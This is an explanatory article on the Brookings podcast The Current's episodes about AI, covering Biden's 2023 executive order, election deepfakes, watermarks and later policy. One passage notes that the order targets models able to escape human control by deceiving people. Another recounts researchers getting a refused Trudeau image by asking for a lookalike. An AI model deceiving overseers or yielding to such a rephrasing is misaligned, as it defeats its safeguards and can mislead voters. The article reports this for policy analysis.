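# AI policy on The Current, the Brookings Institution's news podcast

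## The podcast and its episodes on AI

The Current is a news-analysis podcast from the Brookings Institution, a policy research institute in Washington. In a typical episode, a host spends 10 to 25 minutes asking one or two Brookings researchers about one question in the news, and Brookings publishes the transcript. Most questions concern Congress, elections, wars or the economy. Seven known episodes, released between November 2023 and September 2026, are about artificial intelligence. In the earliest, Nicol Turner Lee explained the executive order on AI that President Joe Biden had signed four days earlier. In the next, from June 2024, Valerie Wirtschafter assessed how much AI was contributing to election disinformation. The later episodes cover jobs, schools, the Vatican's teaching on AI and whether to slow AI development.

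### From "5 on 45" to The Current

The Current began as *5 on 45*, which Brookings describes as real-time commentary on the 45th president, Donald Trump, his administration and Congress. Brookings' page for the old program calls The Current its "new format", and the show's address on Apple Podcasts still contains the words "5 on 45". The page doesn't date the change, but it came by September 2022, since the My Podcast Data directory lists episodes of The Current going back to 16 September that year. Between late April and late May 2026, Brookings' episode notes switched to a longer name, The Brookings Current.

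The podcast continued to comment on news while it was fresh after its format changed. Brookings describes *The Current* as offering "smart, timely, and quick analysis" in short episodes. The Play Podcasts directory lists 50 episodes from 13 September 2024 to 13 May 2026, and 45 of them run between 11 and 25 minutes. The longest, at 55 minutes, is a discussion of housing costs in front of a live audience.

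In Brookings' *Unpacking President Biden's executive order on artificial intelligence*, the host asked Turner Lee seven questions in 17 minutes about an order that covers topics from facial recognition to wages. Turner Lee told listeners that Brookings scholars had "a hundred pages and a few days to read it" before the interviews started. The episode is therefore an expert's first reading of the order, and listeners should not expect it to be as careful as a research paper.

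Several of the AI episodes serve as spoken introductions to such papers. Turner Lee's ended with a reference to a written collection of Brookings scholars' reactions to the order. The host ended Brookings' *What role is AI playing in election disinformation?* (2024) by referring listeners to a longer report by Wirtschafter. The first half of Brookings' *Are students and workers ready for AI?* (2025) starts from a labor-market study that Molly Kinder wrote with three researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale. Listeners who want the evidence behind a claim will usually have to read the written work.

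For years the hosts were members of Brookings' communications staff. Fred Dews, a senior multimedia project manager, interviewed Turner Lee in 2023 and hosted both of Kinder's AI episodes in 2025. The first, *The moral dimension of AI for work and workers* (Kinder and Dews, 2025), was about Pope Francis and the treatment of workers. Adrianna Pita, also on the communications staff, interviewed Wirtschafter in 2024.

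Brookings scholars began to take over as hosts late in 2025. In early November Aslı Aydıntaşbaş, who directs the Turkey Project, talked with a visiting fellow about Syria, and three weeks later Michael O'Hanlon, the director of research for Foreign Policy, did the same on Sudan. Dews returned for the December episode on AI. In most of the episodes listed for 2026, though, a scholar questions colleagues or an outside guest, as in all three AI episodes that year. Rebecca Winthrop introduced *Do AI's risks outweigh the benefits for students and schools?*, and Wirtschafter, the guest in 2024, hosted *Understanding Pope Leo's AI encyclical*. In September Thomas Wright led *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?*

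Dews and Pita asked what an interested outsider would ask, including whether the 2023 order was enough and who was responsible for catching fakes. A colleague of the guest can ask better-informed questions but may also share the guest's premises. In January 2026, for example, the subject was a report from Winthrop's own task force, though she discussed it with Kara Swisher, a technology journalist from outside Brookings.

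### Other Brookings podcasts on technology

TechTank, which is easy to confuse with The Current, is a separate Brookings podcast that comes out every two weeks and covers only technology. Turner Lee and Darrell West co-host it. Brookings holds many of its technology discussions there, at greater length and with more outside guests than on The Current. In *How DOGE is using AI in government*, for example, West questioned Allison Stanger of Middlebury College about the Trump administration's cost-cutting office and its access to federal data.

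In September 2026 the two shows covered nearly the same subject within days of each other. The Current discussed whether the United States could slow AI down, and West recorded the TechTank episode *Weighing the existential risks of AI and the proposals to prevent them* (2026) with two Brookings colleagues, Tom Wheeler and Bill Galston. Brookings lists the TechTank episode on Acast at 38 minutes, about twice the length of a normal episode of The Current.

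The Beijing Brief, from Brookings' John L. Thornton China Center, is a third, separate show. Ryan Hass, the center's director, discussed American and Chinese AI strategies on it with Kyle Chan and R. David Edelman in June 2026, according to the Brookings (2026) transcript. The Current ran excerpts from The Beijing Brief in April 2026, but they covered a planned summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, so the AI discussion is not one of The Current's episodes.

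### The AI episodes and the people in them

Seven Brookings scholars appear in the AI episodes, as guests, hosts or both:

- Nicol Turner Lee is a senior fellow in Governance Studies and directs the Center for Technology Innovation.
- Valerie Wirtschafter is a fellow in Foreign Policy and in the Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative.
- Elham Tabassi directs that initiative and is a senior fellow in Global Economy and Development.
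- Molly Kinder studies how AI affects workers at Brookings Metro, as a fellow in June 2025 and a senior fellow by that December.
- Rebecca Winthrop directs the Center for Universal Education and wrote *The Disengaged Teen* with Jenny Anderson.
- Kyle Chan is a fellow in the Thornton China Center.
- Thomas Wright is a senior fellow in Foreign Policy.

The episodes use a few terms that need defining. Generative AI means AI systems that produce text, images, audio or video. An executive order is a US president's written instruction to federal agencies, which a later president can revoke. A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording made or altered with AI that shows a person saying or doing something they did not. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive, while misinformation is false content spread without that intent. An encyclical, the subject of the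 June 2026 episode, is a formal letter of teaching from a pope.

| Date | Title | Host | Guests | Length | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Nov 2023 | Unpacking President Biden’s executive order on artificial intelligence | Fred Dews | Nicol Turner Lee | 17:02 | Biden's AI order |
| 26 Jun 2024 | What role is AI playing in election disinformation? | Adrianna Pita | Valerie Wirtschafter | 19:14 | AI in elections |
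| 5 Jun 2025 | The moral dimension of AI for work and workers | Fred Dews | Molly Kinder | 29 min | Pope Francis, AI and work |
| 5 Dec 2025 | Are students and workers ready for AI? | Fred Dews | Molly Kinder; Rebecca Winthrop | 19:57 | Jobs and schools |
| 20 Jan 2026 | Do AI’s risks outweigh the benefits for students and schools? | Rebecca Winthrop | Kara Swisher | 19:46 | AI in education |
| 4 Jun 2026 | Understanding Pope Leo’s AI encyclical | Valerie Wirtschafter | Nicol Turner Lee; Elham Tabassi | 23 min | Vatican teaching on AI |
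| 20 or 21 Sep 2026 | Can we slow down AI without losing to China? | Thomas Wright | Elham Tabassi; Kyle Chan | Not listed | Slowing AI; US and China |

The September 2026 episode belongs to The Current, because its page carries the show's cover art and subscription links. A release on Monday 21 September seems more likely than one on Sunday the 20th. The transcript file is dated the 20th, but the transcripts of the June 2024 and June 2025 episodes are dated one day before release, and Brookings last edited the page on the Monday. The 24 minutes Brookings gives is the time needed to read the page, not the length of the audio.

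### How complete the list is

The show rarely covered AI. The two directories together list 47 episodes for 2023 and 2024, two of which are about AI. Of the 50 episodes between September 2024 and May 2026, three are about AI, fewer than the show devoted to Iran in the first five months of 2026.

The table leaves out four related episodes because AI is not their main subject. In April 2023, Cam Kerry discussed TikTok's Chinese ownership and the case for a privacy law. On 25 October 2023, Wirtschafter discussed disinformation in the war between Israel and Hamas. In October 2024, Kathryn Dunn Tenpas mentioned weak guardrails against disinformation in a review of American democracy. In May 2026, two members of Congress, Mark Takano and Kevin Kiley, touched on AI in the classroom during a conversation about schools.

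The directories also have gaps. Neither lists an episode between 18 April and 13 June 2023, when public interest in ChatGPT was new and an AI episode would have been an obvious choice, though the show may have paused. The gap from mid-July to mid-September 2024 is more suspicious. Brookings' notes for the 13 September episode, on the United Nations, link to a page about Kamala Harris's prospects after Biden left the presidential race. Other notes in the listings include links left over by mistake from earlier episodes. This looks like the same mistake, which would mean that at least one episode from that summer is missing.

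The record of episodes is thinnest for the summer and autumn of 2026, so an AI episode from those months could easily be missing. The Libsyn directory's page for Brookings' *Understanding Pope Leo’s AI encyclical* (2026) shows one later episode, on the Strait of Hormuz. The only known episode after that is the September discussion of slowing AI down.

The December 2025 transcript contains a fainter hint of a missing episode. Dews greeted Kinder with "welcome back" and spoke of "every time I talk to you about AI on this podcast", but the directories list only one earlier AI conversation between them, from June. This may just be a friendly way of talking. The table is probably complete from mid-September 2024 to early June 2026 and fairly reliable for the year before July 2024. For the gaps, it includes only the episodes that have turned up.

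### Whose views the episodes carry

Brookings does not take an institutional position on AI policy through the show. The pages for the 2023 and 2024 episodes both end with the statement that each publication "represents the sole views of its author(s)". When Turner Lee welcomes an executive order or Winthrop backs age limits for AI companions, each speaks as an individual scholar, and their colleagues are free to disagree.

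The same closing statement says that "a diverse array of funders" supports the institution, without naming any. Brookings has named Google, Meta and Microsoft as donors in disclosures attached to other technology commentary. Donors change from year to year, so those disclosures don't show who was giving in late 2026. They are relevant to these episodes because the guests discuss what technology companies should do. Turner Lee mentioned Google's early work on labeling AI-made content, and Wirtschafter spent several minutes on the industry's voluntary safeguards. Nothing in the transcripts suggests that a donor shaped what either of them said, but neither episode's page names the three companies.

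## Nicol Turner Lee on Biden's 2023 executive order

Four days after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, Nicol Turner Lee said on The Current that it was "a way overdue document" and the most comprehensive one the country had on AI. She also called it a beginning. She said several times that Congress would have to back the order with law, because an executive order mostly instructs federal agencies and the next president might not want it.

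Turner Lee pointed to harms from software that helps decide who gets credit or a mortgage, facial recognition in police work, and AI tools in schools and hospitals. She also mentioned generative AI's ability to copy a person's face and voice. She said people often don't know that an algorithm played a part in a decision about them, because nobody has to tell them.

Turner Lee didn't expect Congress to move fast. She wasn't sure a law would pass if it took as long as it had taken "to get our House in order", a joke about the three weeks the House of Representatives had just spent without a speaker. Both parties were worried about AI, but they had a budget to pass first.

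### Her points and the text of the order

Dews asked whether the order's plans for watermarking covered all AI-made content or only the government's. Turner Lee answered that there was "not a lot of clarity." *Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, answers most of the question. It did not require companies to label anything. It gave the Commerce Department 240 days to report on ways to label AI-made content, detect it and trace where content came from, and another 180 days to write guidance on those tools. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, then had 180 days to tell agencies how to label what they publish. If both offices had used all their time, agencies would have received their instructions in June 2025, five months after President Trump revoked the order.

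Turner Lee hoped that companies would copy the government's practice or help to improve it. Biden mildly encouraged them by asking the council that writes federal purchasing rules to consider adding the guidance to those rules. She was less sure that ordinary people would ever look for a watermark, and wondered whether a plain statement that AI had made a decision would help them more. The separate question of whether watermarks work at all came up in Wirtschafter's episode the following June.

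On privacy, Turner Lee argued that AI systems run on personal data, so without a national standard for what companies may collect, including biometric data such as face scans, "it's still a Wild West." Dews said that the order called on Congress to pass a privacy law, and Turner Lee agreed. That call is in the fact sheet that the White House issued with the order, not in the order's privacy section. Cameron Kerry, a colleague who has pushed for a privacy law for more than a decade, pointed this out in *Will the White House AI Executive Order deliver on its promises?*, Brookings' round-up of scholars' reactions from the same week. Kerry had also called for a comprehensive privacy law on The Current, in an April 2023 episode about TikTok.

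The privacy section mainly concerns the government's own practices and did not limit what companies could collect. Agencies had to identify the personal data they buy from brokers, and the National Science Foundation had to fund a research network on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people use data while exposing less about the individuals in it. Turner Lee described the research part accurately.

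On civil rights, Turner Lee argued that existing law already applies to AI. A company that collects no data on race can still break the law, since other data, such as an address, can stand in for it. Biden took the same approach when he directed the attorney general to coordinate enforcement of existing civil rights laws. He also gave the housing department 180 days to explain how tenant-screening software might violate the Fair Housing Act, and the attorney general a year to report on AI in criminal justice, including bail, sentencing and predictive policing. Turner Lee considered this an advance on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a White House statement of principles from October 2022.

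Turner Lee was troubled that the order mostly concerned federal agencies, because she worried most about people outside government who ran systems that nobody else could inspect. The order's text supports her concern in ways she didn't have time to mention. Biden only "encouraged" the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises lenders, to act, because the order's definition of an agency excludes independent regulators. Under its closing section, the order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. Someone whose loan application a biased algorithm had rejected would have gained no new way to challenge the decision.

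Turner Lee also pointed listeners to the passages on workers, which cover surveillance, pay and the downsides of automation. The order required the Labor Department to publish voluntary best practices for employers and to study how well government programs could help people who lose their jobs to AI. The department also had to remind employers that they must pay workers monitored by AI for all the hours they work, which a 1938 law already required.

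She thought the order would show other governments that "we're finally taking a stance", and she linked it to Vice President Kamala Harris's speech at the AI Safety Summit in Britain that week. The order's international section required the State Department to encourage allies to support voluntary commitments like those American companies had made, and the Commerce Department to plan for common technical standards. The timing helped, because the G7 group of rich democracies published a similar code of conduct for AI developers on the day Biden signed, as Andrew Wyckoff noted in the Brookings round-up. Turner Lee said allies and competitors were already ahead on privacy law.

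### What the government could demand of companies

Dews described the order's contents as "voluntary guidelines", and Turner Lee called them "more like guidance". These descriptions were wrong for developers of the largest models but right for most companies. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classes the order as applying mainly to government.

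Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets a president place demands on industry for national defense, to require those developers to report to the government. They had to disclose what training they were doing or planning, who held the finished model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), and how they protected both from theft or attack. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws.

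Until the Commerce Department set other criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power they had. At full speed, a cluster of that size would take about eleven and a half days to reach the 10²⁶ threshold.

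The interview did not cover the reason for these rules. The order defines the models of concern as those that might help non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, find and exploit software flaws automatically, or escape human control by deceiving people. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote the testing guidelines the order required, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run of a model's ability to help with biological weapons, hack or copy itself. Turner Lee raised national security mainly in connection with military AI, which the order left to a later memorandum.

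In that first period, the reporting rules required companies to share the results of any tests they ran, but did not require them to run tests. The government also could not use the rules to stop a release, however alarming the results.

Turner Lee mentioned the Defense Production Act once, near the end, but she spoke as if Biden had needed it for the whole order. Only the reporting rules relied on it. A president can instruct agencies without such a law, and Biden used that power to reach some private suppliers indirectly. For example, agencies that fund biology research had to require the scientists they fund to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. Biden used emergency economic powers for a planned rule that would have required cloud companies to report foreign customers training large models.

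### How three colleagues read the order

Mark MacCarthy agreed with Turner Lee that Congress had to act, but he wrote in the Brookings round-up that, outside national security, the order offered "pretty slim pickings" for anyone looking for new requirements on companies. He also faulted the administration for naming almost none of the new powers that agencies would need. Turner Lee saw more value in the guidance because she considered it a first draft with language that Congress could borrow.

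John Villasenor objected to the part of the order that MacCarthy thought had some force. He argued that Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to secure supplies for national defense, and that Biden had stretched it into "a comprehensive new regulatory framework" for companies developing large models. He also feared that a government list of computing clusters, and of the security around model weights, would become a target list for foreign hackers. Better security for the list might have met the second objection, but the first is harder to answer because it applies to any president who regulates a new industry through a defense law. It is also a good argument for Turner Lee's conclusion that Congress should write the rules.

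The economist Anton Korinek was more enthusiastic about the parts of the order that the interview didn't cover. He had already called for regulation of the most advanced AI models, and he wrote that the order would let him "sleep a little better tonight". On jobs, Turner Lee was content that the order recognized the problem, while Korinek wanted the government to go much further and prepare for AI that could do virtually all white-collar work relatively soon.

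### A year of work, then revocation

Turner Lee predicted that "a new president, a new wave of other issues" would weaken the order if Congress did nothing. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote in the same week's round-up that the next president could overturn it "with the stroke of a pen". Her prediction was a safe one, but still worth making to listeners who had just heard how comprehensive the order was.

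In a one-year review by Brookings (2024), Courtney Radsch cited the administration's own report card, in which agencies had met all 150 of the order's requirements. A new AI Safety Institute within NIST had signed agreements with leading companies to test their models. The budget office had issued rules for AI that affects people's rights or safety, such as software that screens job applicants or identifies criminal suspects. Agencies had to test these systems under realistic conditions and, where rights were at stake, check whether they treated some groups worse than others.

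Meeting a requirement often meant publishing a document. In the same review, Sorelle Friedler wondered whether agencies would comply with the new rules. An order from Trump's first term already required agencies to list their uses of AI. The Justice Department's 2023 list had four entries, none of them facial recognition, although congressional auditors had found that the department used it extensively. If the government struggles to get a full account of AI from its own departments, Turner Lee was right to doubt that it could police opaque private systems.

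Turner Lee repeated in the review that it was still unclear how anyone would identify and correct civil rights violations, and she again asked Congress to write the order's safeguards into law. By then Trump, who was running for president again, had said he would revoke the order.

He did so on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to a note in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. Three days later he signed a new order that required officials to review everything agencies had done under the old one (Federal Register, 2025). According to Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, the new order also led to an AI Action Plan built around innovation, infrastructure and global influence.

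The repeal also ended the reporting duty for the largest models, which Wheeler had called the most consequential part of the 2023 order. The one-year review had suggested that work inside agencies might outlast a repeal, and some of it did. In April 2025 the budget office replaced its rules on agencies' use of AI with new ones that kept a chief AI officer at each agency and still required testing for "high-impact" uses. In June the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which continued to test models. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide, also stayed in place, but NIST had published it before Biden signed the order.

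### Federal and state law since then

Turner Lee also predicted that "the little wins will probably get through faster than the harder ones". That has been true in Congress so far. The clearest little win is the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

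Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and Beier and MacCarthy (2026) were still asking for one in July 2026, in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*. But narrow bills usually pass before broad ones, so this forecast was also a fairly safe one. Turner Lee's bolder hope was that the order would nudge Congress into thinking about AI legislation or passing it. Members have clearly thought about it. In *Governing the AI Transition*, Wheeler (2026) counted more than 300 AI bills in Congress and about 1,200 in state legislatures.

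State legislatures have done more. Turner Lee warned in the one-year review that states would step in if Congress didn't, and that this would make a national law harder to pass. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require similar steps from 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The act covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and gives them 72 hours to report incidents. An Illinois law that takes effect at the same time will be the first to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

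These three laws restore some of the disclosure Biden required under the Defense Production Act, and a new president can't revoke them by executive order. But they deal with the safety of the most powerful models and do little for the borrowers and crime suspects Turner Lee worried about.

The Trump administration has relied more on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a one-page accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX and the president of OpenAI. The companies agreed to set up "robust internal controls", hire an independent auditor to check them and form a board committee to read the results, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". It sets out no consequences for a company that ignores it, as The News International's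 *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) pointed out.

Wheeler had anticipated this problem, writing in *The empty national AI policy framework* that Trump's plan for national AI policy "comes up empty". In October, Wheeler (2026) objected in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the accord lets AI companies decide how far their own oversight should go. He had made a similar complaint about Biden's order, much of which he thought offered guidance where the country needed enforceable rules. The accord includes outside audits, which Biden's reporting rules did not require. But Biden's officials had said they were prepared to go to court over those rules, and the accord gives the government nothing comparable to enforce.

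The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in time. A new Congress will make that decision, with Democrats controlling both houses from January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), expects AI to be at the top of Congress's agenda. Any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

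## Valerie Wirtschafter on AI and election disinformation

In June 2024, Valerie Wirtschafter spoke on The Current, mainly about that year's elections. She argued that AI was strengthening existing kinds of disinformation more than it was creating a new one. She also explained how watermarks work and how easily they fail, nearly eight months after Turner Lee had wondered whether ordinary people would ever look for one.

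People who want to mislead voters don't need AI, because they can take a real clip out of context. In the Brookings transcript, Wirtschafter calls the technology "an added bonus" for them. It removes the grammatical errors that used to give misleading messages away and makes it easier to tailor the messages to individuals. It also makes it possible for people who lack technical skill or don't speak the voters' language to produce them.

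So far, though, she had seen little sign that many people were using AI this way. For *The impact of generative AI in a global election year*, a Brookings report from early 2024, she had searched more than 300,000 notes that X users wrote to correct misleading posts. Just over 1 percent mentioned AI. The share was 6 percent among about 1,300 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated false since the launch of ChatGPT. She thought both figures were probably too low, and neither can include fakes that nobody recognized.

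Her earlier episode, *Parsing disinformation in the Israel-Hamas conflict*, described old clips and video-game footage that spread on X partly because popular posts earned money. In June 2024 she recalled that many misleading images from the war's early days were real pictures taken years earlier or in another conflict.

### The liar's dividend

Wirtschafter thought AI did the most damage by giving people an excuse to deny the truth, which they can use even if nobody has made a deepfake. Once voters know that AI can imitate a voice or a face, a politician caught in a genuine recording can call it a fake without offering any evidence. Whoever released the recording then has to show that AI didn't make it, which is hard to do quickly. Meanwhile, supporters who don't want to believe the recording have a reason not to.

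The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend. Wirtschafter didn't use the term in the interview, but she had used it in her report, and her main example there came from Argentina. A few days before the first round of the 2023 presidential election, recordings circulated of a man offering government jobs in exchange for sex. The voice was supposedly Carlos Melconian's, whom the candidate Patricia Bullrich wanted as economy minister. Bullrich dismissed the recordings as fabricated, possibly with AI. Melconian was less categorical, saying, "Even if it were me, what does this say? Nothing." When Wirtschafter wrote, nobody had established whether the recordings were genuine.

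If this is right, warnings about deepfakes can also do harm, because they teach people the excuse. This is partly why Wirtschafter wanted to raise awareness without spreading a "sense of doom". Her report also cited a survey experiment in which voters became more likely to support a politician after someone called a true scandal "misinformation".

The excuse soon appeared in the American campaign, when Trump falsely claimed in August 2024 that AI had produced a photograph of a crowd waiting for Kamala Harris at Detroit's airport. Tech Brew's *What happened to the AI election* (2024) listed the growing habit of dismissing real campaign photos as one of the year's few widely reported cases of AI's influence. Wirtschafter's most important claim is also the hardest to test, because true stories that voters dismissed are much harder to count than deepfakes.

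### Cases, and the places most at risk

The best-known fake of the year was a robocall before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024. It used a copy of Biden's voice to urge Democrats to stay home and save their votes for November. Wirtschafter noted that people exposed it very quickly, but she attributed this to the number of people watching a presidential race. If the fake were about a city council candidate, there might be no reporter with time to check it. In a country without a free press, the people who would normally expose it may not be able to work at all.

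Timing also matters. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a recording spread in which a party leader, Michal Šimečka, seemed to discuss rigging the vote. Fact-checkers soon doubted it, but Slovakia restricts campaign coverage in the 48 hours before an election, which kept their doubts from spreading widely. Meta's policy on manipulated media also covered fake video but not fake audio. Wirtschafter feared that a targeted robocall on Election Day in the United States would likewise come too late for anyone to correct.

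She had seen only scattered cases elsewhere. In Taiwan, deepfakes were meant to draw the eventual winner of the presidential election into scandal and to stir up fears about relations with the United States. In India, they showed celebrities endorsing candidates, as well as beloved figures who had died.

Wirtschafter cited Belarus as an example of a possible benefit. The country's exiled opposition created a chatbot that campaigned as a candidate despite a ban on opposition candidates, and the authorities couldn't identify or imprison it. She said that it "did run for office", which slightly overstates its role, since it never appeared on a ballot. It could still spread a message that would have put a human candidate in danger.

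Later cases support her concern about places where fewer people are checking. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had stopped Iranian operatives who were trying to place almost 100 fabricated stories, under the names of seven invented reporters, in small and medium-sized news outlets. A researcher quoted in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) said some legitimate outlets had published the work.

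R Street Institute's *AI and the 2024 Election Part III* describes a risk the interview didn't cover. A campaign will rebut lies about its own candidate, but nobody has the same interest in defending how a county runs its election. When a fake video of someone tearing up ballots in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, spread in October 2024, R Street thought the government was right to respond to it.

### Detection, watermarks and provenance

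Wirtschafter described three ways to identify an AI-made image:

- **Detection software** looks for patterns in the pixels and estimates the probability that AI made the image. It needs no cooperation from whoever made the image, but quality varies enormously, and some of the better tools weren't public. A detector can also clear a fake or condemn a real photograph, and the second mistake would help a politician who wanted to deny a true scandal.
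- **A watermark** is a signal that the image generator adds when it makes the picture. It can be a word stamped across the image or changes to the pixels too small to see. Finding a hidden one takes technical skill and perhaps more time than a campaign allows, and editing can destroy it.
- **Content provenance** attaches a record of where an image was made and how it was edited, which Wirtschafter compared to a nutrition label. Anyone can get rid of the record by taking a screenshot, because the screenshot is a new file.

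Watermarks and provenance also depend on the companies that make image generators. If only some take part, people may assume that an unmarked image is real. The 2023 order called for federal guidance on labeling but did not require companies to follow it.

None of the three methods catches a real photograph with a false caption. Wirtschafter recommended checking for this with a reverse image search, which can show where a picture appeared earlier.

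Companies can also block their tools from making certain images. Wirtschafter and her colleagues asked an image generator for a picture of Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, and it rejected the prompt. They then asked for someone who looked a lot like the Canadian leader and got what was "basically" Trudeau. She still thought such limits were worth having. She was more impressed that OpenAI had held back a tool that could copy a voice from 15 seconds of audio.

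These defenses were still weak two years later. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Most couldn't recognize AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had produced the material themselves. In further tests in October, chatbots would still make fake election images.

Labeling a political message as AI-generated may not make it less persuasive. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which messages about public policy moved opinion by almost 10 percentage points, whether the label named AI or a human expert as the author. Most participants believed the labels. This result may not apply to deepfakes, because a recording of a politician taking a bribe is worthless as evidence once people know it is fake, while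 a good argument for paying student athletes is just as good if a machine wrote it.

### Who should act

Pita pointed out that much of this checking seemed to fall to the viewer. Wirtschafter said others shared the responsibility.

She praised the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone calls, for declaring the New Hampshire robocall illegal and proposing a fine of about $6 million. But she regretted reports that it was competing with the Federal Election Commission over who was in charge of AI in elections. The FCC finalized the fine in September 2024, a month after a phone company that had carried the calls agreed to pay $1 million. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the call, of criminal charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. The robocall was about as clear a case as prosecutors could expect,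 so the acquittal makes her praise for enforcement look a little optimistic.

Wirtschafter expected less from Congress. A Senate committee had approved several bills on AI and elections, and she thought a narrow one might pass but "wouldn't count on it". Dale Leal (2026) reported in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the use of AI in politics was still unregulated at the federal level in October 2026.

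That left the companies, which she thought had done useful work but had commercial reasons to release new tools quickly. She wanted them to publish more about foreign influence operations and to share what they found. She proposed that when one platform identified a harmful AI-made image, it add the image to a common database so that others could spot it. Platforms already do something similar with terrorist content by exchanging numerical fingerprints of images and videos they have removed. Her report also suggested that companies ask for extra proof of identity from anyone who wants to generate images of a candidate.

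Voters needed to know where to find official information about voting and to check it again after a surprising call or post. Election offices needed training in basic cybersecurity, because AI makes it easier to write convincing emails that trick staff into giving up passwords. Two weeks after the midterms, Bode and Groome (2026) wrote in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that many offices still lacked the money and expertise to deal with AI.

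Wirtschafter drew two lessons from abroad. Taiwan, an obvious target for China, had built a large network of fact-checkers, run national awareness campaigns and worked to build trust in the media. She admired the broad agreement behind this effort. In Brazil, the electoral court had banned deepfakes around elections, which at least made clear what was prohibited. She was more cautious about this example because Brazilians disagree about how their government treats political speech, and American law protects such speech more strongly.

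### The 2024 and 2026 elections

Her assessment of 2024 held up well. VICE's *Did AI deepfakes change the 2024 US election* reported that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research center, had found only 27 viral pieces of AI-made content during that year's European elections. OpenAI shut down more than 20 influence operations, none of which had gained much traction. R Street found no evidence that deepfakes had meaningfully affected the American results. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a wider review, Simon and Altay (2025) concluded that traditional sources of influence had mattered more than AI.

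The public had expected much worse. Six weeks before the US election, more than half of Americans were extremely or very concerned that people would use AI to spread misleading information, according to Brookings' *When it Comes to Understanding AI's Impact on Elections* (2025). The article attributed this concern to a "sky is falling" story based on very little evidence, as Wirtschafter had warned.

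By 2026, however, her observation that few people were using these tools in elections was out of date. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports that researchers who track political advertising had found 33 ads made or enhanced with AI by May and at least 164 by early September. By October they had found 220, backed by more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The true totals are almost certainly higher, because federal law doesn't require labels and neither do many states.

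These figures measure advertising that contains AI, and much of it isn't meant to fool anyone about how it was made. Much of it also tries to tie opponents to unpopular figures, as campaigns have always done. One ad showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton. Another, from Maine, had Barack Obama patting a Republican on the back as he held a pile of cash, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*. AI gives campaigns a cheap way to make such footage, which fits Wirtschafter's view that AI amplifies what people were already doing.

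Other ads were closer to the deepfakes people had feared. A group called Citizens for Sanity posted six ads with AI-made content mocking James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas. PolitiFact reported that in one, a lifelike Talarico declared that "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist". Talarico became one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year and won. Javaid (2026) argues in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the AI ads didn't change how people voted. Talarico's victory is weak evidence for that by itself, since he might have won by more without them.

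### Is AI more persuasive?

Wirtschafter mentioned only briefly that AI could make messages more persuasive, giving better grammar and personal tailoring as examples. Experiments have since shown that it can, and by more than those examples suggest.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran the most demanding test in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI model or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with AI about something unrelated to politics.

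AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, who included four world champions and had researched the issues in advance. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised donations by 21 pence per person over the control group, compared with 7 pence for canvassers.

Most of the advantage seems to come from volume. AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The most worrying result for disinformation is that the number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants largely couldn't tell which claims were accurate.

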